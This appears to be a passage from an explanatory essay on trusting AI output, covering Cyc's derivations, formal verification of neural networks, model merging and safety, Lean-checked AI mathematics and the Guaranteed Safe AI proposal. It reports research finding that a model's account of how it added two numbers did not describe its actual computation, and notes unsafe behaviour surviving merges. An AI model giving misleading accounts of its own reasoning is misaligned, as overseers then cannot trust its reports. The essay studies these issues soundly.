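In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue that trust in high-stakes decisions requires derivations. Lenat started Cyc, and Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models. They complain that training makes the output of language models plausible but not necessarily correct. In one of their examples, ChatGPT supported a medical claim by citing a nonexistent article, which it attributed to a real journal and to people who had published there.

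"Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI" lists 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI needs, beginning with explanation. Anyone who keeps asking "why?" should eventually reach basic facts with a recorded source. Cyc's reasoner produces this chain of reasons for every argument, drawing on tens of millions of statements that took about 2,000 person-years to write.

Lenat and Marcus's main example is the question of whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc assumes the person is not smiling and derives a contradiction from six everyday rules, such as that people love their children and that people smile when something makes them happy. The logic is sound, but the rules are only usually true, so Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument, not a theorem. If each of the six rules fails in at most 5 per cent of such cases, the conclusion holds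 in at least 70 per cent. Cyc often produces arguments with a hundred steps. If those steps use a hundred rules that each fail 1 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives a minimum of zero. Lenat and Marcus also warn about long chains of rules that are only usually true.

Cyc can also find valid arguments for both sides of a question. In another of their examples, Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. One rule is that most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, and another is that most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque. Cyc gives priority to the more specific argument and answers "Basque". A reader who saw only the argument for Spanish could check every step without learning that Cyc had also found a more specific argument for Basque. The rule about Vitoria is hypothetical. Most homes there are actually Spanish-speaking, so a program that used the rule would give a false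 answer about most residents, even though every step of its reasoning was valid.

Lenat and Marcus's most persuasive example is a project with the Cleveland Clinic. Researchers had databases of patients' genomes and diseases, but the correlations between mutations and diseases were very noisy. For each correlation, Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain it, such as one leading from a mutation through a protein and a chemical reaction to early osteoporosis. These chains usually implied something else researchers could check in the patient database, such as slightly raised vitamin D. The derivation was useful because it produced testable predictions, so the trust came partly from measurement. Lenat and Marcus give no figures for how often the predictions held.

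Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not deep or broad enough, and that it handles language less well than a chatbot. Understanding ordinary sentences takes a lot of knowledge that nobody writes down. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", a reader knows that "its" refers to the horse because horses have heads and barns don't. Cyc's staff found many of their rules by studying such sentences, and there is no way to count the rules still missing.

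Cyc's search for arguments is also incomplete. Its general theorem prover, which could in principle find any derivation, timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so the team switched it off around 2013. Cyc now relies on over 1,100 specialised reasoners. When they find no argument for a claim, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

Mistakes in translating the world into symbols are harder to fix than either of these. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate into Cyc's formal language the question of whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result looked nearly right at first, but it had the date touching the object. They suggest that Cyc could repair such drafts, and it probably could repair this one, since a rule that dates cannot touch things would expose the mistake. If GPT-3 had instead written the wrong date, no rule of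 common sense would have caught it. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but any conclusion that depends on an undetected one will still have a valid derivation.

### A program's trace and a model's account of itself

Language models can also give reasons for their answers, and these may look much like a trace. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared such an account with what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while a parallel pathway determined the last digit. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

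When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying 1. They interpreted this to mean that the model had learned to explain sums from texts where people explain them, but had to find its own way of doing them.

The model's account justifies the answer but doesn't describe how the model reached it. Carrying the 1 proves that 36 + 59 = 95, so a reader who checks those steps can accept the answer. But the account is misleading about when the model is likely to fail. The schoolbook method has no carry to forget in 31 + 42, yet the model could still answer 63 or 83 instead of 73 if its estimate is too coarse.

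A program's trace does support predictions of this kind. For example, it shows that deleting Eva's temperature reading would withdraw her admission. To test a model's account in the same way, researchers must alter its activations and check whether the answer changes as the account implies. Anthropic's tracing method works on a simplified replacement for the network, and Anthropic's researchers found the results satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

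A reader can check a sum from its derivation alone, because the derivation is short and complete. When the stated reasons are too weak to prove the answer, the reader also has to trust the model. For example, if a model recommends sending a patient home and mentions her normal temperature, the reader has to trust that it took the rest of her record into account, because the explanation doesn't show that it did.

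### What verification of a network can prove

A network's outputs can have derivations too. Formal verification proves that a network has a stated property for every input in a region, including untested inputs. For example, a developer could use it to prove that the output of the small temperature network, max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), never exceeds 3 for patients between 36 and 40 °C, where *x* ranges from −1 to 3.

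1. The tool calculates the range of each neuron. The first can reach 3 and the second can reach 1, so the output is at most 4. That is too loose, because the two neurons are never active together.
2. The tool splits the region at 0. For *x* from 0 to 3, the second neuron is 0 and the output is at most 3. For *x* from −1 to 0, the first neuron is 0 and the output is at most 1.
3. Both parts satisfy the claim, so it holds for the whole region.

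Each such neuron may need a split, so a network with *n* of them can require up to 2ⁿ cases. Good tools avoid most splits by calculating tighter ranges.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far such tools have come. In each problem, a tool had to prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit. The networks and properties included these:

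| Task | Network | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 45 networks with 300 neurons each | up to ten requirements on the advice, over ranges of flight conditions |
| remaining life of an aircraft part | three convolutional networks | the estimate stays within an expected range, or changes in the right direction |
| classifying sentences for safety | 128 neurons in one hidden layer | reworded versions of a sentence all get the same class |
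| labelling small photographs | transformers with two or three layers | the label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel value |
| labelling large photographs | 138 million weights | the label survives small changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 and found counterexamples in 1,182.

The properties are much narrower than "the output is correct". A proof that small changes to a photograph won't change its label applies only near that photograph, and it would still hold if the label were wrong. In the sentence task, a separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only a box of such numbers around the reworded versions, so a rewording outside the box has no guarantee. The aircraft part comes closest to a logic program, because some of its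 properties are if-then rules whose conditions are ranges of sensor readings.

Guarantees also become rarer as the permitted changes grow. One set of classifiers was trained to make proofs easier. With changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value, a standard-width network from this set labelled 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and the tool could guarantee the correct label for 66.0 per cent. With changes of up to 8/255, another network of the same design labelled 57.2 per cent correctly, and the tool could guarantee the correct label for 35.5 per cent.

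Verifiers have bugs too. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, yet eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. The winner made one such error, NeuralSAT made 94, and an unfinished newcomer made 955. Vibecheck, which came second, made none, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", which usually means that a language model wrote the code. For now, people trust a verifier partly on its record. A long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for tools to output proofs that other programs can check.

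Rounding creates a further gap because many tools assume exact arithmetic, while a real network rounds its numbers, and different software can round them differently. Ladner and colleagues fixed the software version for the competition but acknowledge that the answer in borderline cases depends on the implementation.

The competition also shows why larger networks are hard to verify. To have problems with known answers, the organisers include a set that encodes logic puzzles as small networks, so that a tool can prove the property exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Verifying networks in general is therefore at least as hard as solving such puzzles, and no known method solves all of them quickly. Current language models have billions of weights, and a property such as "gives sound medical advice" has no agreed mathematical form for a tool to prove.

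### Do proofs survive merging?

For programs without `not`, a proof that a program derives a conclusion survives any union. A proof that it never derives something may not survive. Suppose the pharmacy's program consists of the fact `gives(ana, penicillin).` and the allergy clinic has this program:

```
allergic(ana, penicillin).
danger(X) :- gives(X, D), allergic(X, D).
```

Each department can prove that its own program never derives `danger(ana)`, but the union of the programs does derive it. A reasoner can find the problem immediately by listing all the conclusions of such a union.

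A certificate can make this recheck easier. To prove that the clinic's program never derives `danger(ana)`, it is enough to give a set of statements that contains the program's facts, contains the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are in the set, and leaves out `danger(ana)`. The set with only `allergic(ana, penicillin)` meets these requirements. If the same set also meets them for another program, the two programs combined never derive `danger(ana)` either. The set fails for the pharmacy's program because it lacks the pharmacy's fact, and adding that fact would bring in `danger(ana)`. Programs with `not` need more care, but the module theorem gives conditions under which their stable models can be calculated from the parts.

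When two single neurons share a property, their average can have it too. The neurons at the strict and lenient hospitals both give every uncleared patient at 39 °C or above a score of at least 0, which means at least a 50 per cent chance of admission. The averaged neuron's score is the average of these two scores, so it is also at least 0. This reasoning fails for networks with more neurons. The two temperature networks with opposite neuron orders both provably output at least 2 for every patient two or more degrees from normal, but the network made by averaging them does not.

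Song and Zheng give a general bound for averaging two models:

loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (*L*/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two lists of weights, and *L* limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change. The bound explains why models close to a shared base are safer to average, but it is hard to turn into a guarantee. Nobody knows a useful value of *L* for a large language model, and the temperature network has no finite *L* because its loss comes to a sharp peak halfway between the two orderings. Even a small rise in the average loss could hide a serious failure on a few inputs. The dependable approach is to verify the merged network from scratch, but the tools can handle only some kinds of network and property.

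### Safety and calibration after merging

A record of safe behaviour is even less transferable than a proof, because it covers only the model that produced it. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that popular merging methods pass on misalignment along with expertise, so a single unsafe model can make the merged model unsafe. Their remedy treats safety as another skill. They generate examples for safety and for each specialty, and use both sets to decide how to combine the models.

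*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that merging only safe models can still produce an unsafe one. *AlignMerge* (2025) reports "a small but important set of failure modes" when models made by plain weight merging are given harmful prompts. Some of these failures are borderline answers that stay below the threshold of an automatic toxicity filter, so a developer who relies on the filter alone would miss them. The paper proposes a merging method that limits how far the merged model can move away from safe behaviour.

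A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. A merge can damage calibration while leaving most answers unchanged, as happened when Ito and colleagues averaged very wide classifiers. In the admission neuron, a score of 2 means an 88 per cent chance, and halving the score lowers it to 73 per cent. The decision stays the same, but a doctor who reviews every case below 80 per cent would now review this one. Rescaling the scores can repair the damage if the developer has labelled cases to compare them with.

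*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) proposes merging the weights of a model trained to follow instructions with those of its base model, to get a better trade-off between alignment and calibration. On a test of toxic text, the safety scores of two merged models fell as the share of base weights rose, then levelled off near the base model's 43 to 60 per cent. On a test of hazardous knowledge, scores hardly changed, and one of the models stayed between 60 and 62 per cent.

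The paper argues that any such mixture is inherently at least as safe as the base model. Its measurements on two models and two tests are consistent with this, but "inherently" is too strong, because a shared base only makes a loss barrier less likely. Song and Zheng list preserving safety and uncertainty estimates through a merge as an open challenge in medicine, where it is especially important that confident answers are right.

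### When a network proposes and a checker verifies

A program may be able to verify a network's output even if nobody can verify the network itself. Mathematics suits this approach because finding a proof can take years, while checking a fully detailed one is mechanical. In Lean, a language for writing such proofs, a small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic. The kernel will reject any proof with an invalid step, even if the network produced it by guessing or by reasoning in ways that nobody understands.

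In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions by its Astra model to ten open problems, with a Lean proof for each. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no instances of "sorry", the Lean keyword that marks a step left unproved. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model generated the arguments, while the company's staff helped to formalise them and take responsibility for their correctness.

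A much larger release followed on October 6. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents results from an unreleased model, which on average used about as much computing for each result as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, and the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results.

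Only about 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within two days of publication, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers in which experts had found a significant error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

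Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. These failures make no difference to a theorem with a sound Lean proof, because the proof is valid however many attempts came before it. But a reader judging an unformalised result has to rely on the model's record, which is of little use if it contains only apparent successes.

Repeated attempts also require a very accurate checker. Suppose 1 per cent of a network's proposed proofs are correct, and a reviewer accepts every correct proof but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, the reviewer accepts 100 correct proofs and 99 wrong ones, so about half of the accepted proofs are wrong. A human referee or a second language model could easily make that many mistakes. Lean's kernel should make practically none, so it adds much more assurance than another opinion would.

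But the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to check that this statement means what the paper claims, and that the file doesn't assume something convenient as an extra axiom. Small differences in definition can matter. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who forgets this when formalising a claim about differences can correctly prove a statement that differs from the one they intended.

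Such gaps have already appeared in OpenAI's results. In September the company released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does reflect a solution, so the problem is probably not fatal. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has not checked the argument in the paper, and mathematicians cannot rely on the paper to understand the proof that Lean did check.

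The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, is about what was proved. On October 26 OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists mathematically, and described this as part of another prize problem. After a committee of physicists released the Lean code, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, called the claim extremely misleading. It argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description does not accept without proof of further properties. The post is openly hostile to OpenAI, but readers can easily check its objection against that description. If the objection is right, Lean has certified a valid proof of a weaker result than the announcement suggested.

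The same division of labour works outside mathematics wherever people can define success precisely. A network could propose the hospital's weekly rota, and a short program could confirm that every ward has a nurse on every shift. No program can confirm in this way that Ana is well enough to go home.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend such guarantees to AI systems that act in the world. The group includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their approach has three components:

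- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a limit on a probability. Suppose a hospital's specification is that the chance that a patient has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and is sent home must be below 1 in 10,000. In its world model, 1 in 1,000 patients has sepsis, and 5 per cent of those have no fever. If the system admits everyone with a fever and sends everyone else home, the chance is 0.001 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000, so the verifier can prove that the system meets the specification.

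Now suppose that 20 per cent of the hospital's sepsis patients really have no fever. The true chance is then 1 in 5,000, twice the limit, although the proof contains no mistake. As in Eva's case, a correct derivation doesn't guarantee a true conclusion, because the premise may be false, and here the premise is a whole model of the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the problem by asking for world models that represent their own uncertainty. If the hospital's model allowed any figure from 5 to 20 per cent, the verifier would have to consider the worst case and would refuse the certificate. This helps with numbers known to be uncertain, but not with possibilities that nobody included, such as a drug that suppresses fever. If a modeller widens every range to be safe, there may also be no useful system that passes.

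Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that the threats people most want to rule out involve systems such as the human body, for which nobody has detailed enough models or measurements. He also points out that a guarantee about a deployed machine would require ongoing physical inspection, because a proof about a design does not show that the machine still matches it.

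A system can also meet a specification in a harmful way. "No patient with sepsis goes home" is easy to write down, but a system could satisfy it by admitting everyone and filling the beds that other patients need. Each extra condition excludes one bad way of meeting the specification, and the people writing it have to think of that way first.

These objections are strongest against guarantees about harm in general and weaker where engineers already have good models and agreed limits, as with the collision-avoidance networks in the verification competition. The proposal also doesn't require anyone to understand or verify a large language model, because the model could write a small controller or a plan, along with a proof, and the verifier would check only those. Even without a complete guarantee, writing down the world model gives other people something specific to dispute, such as the 5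 per cent of sepsis patients without a fever, whereas an assumption in a network's weights is much harder to find.
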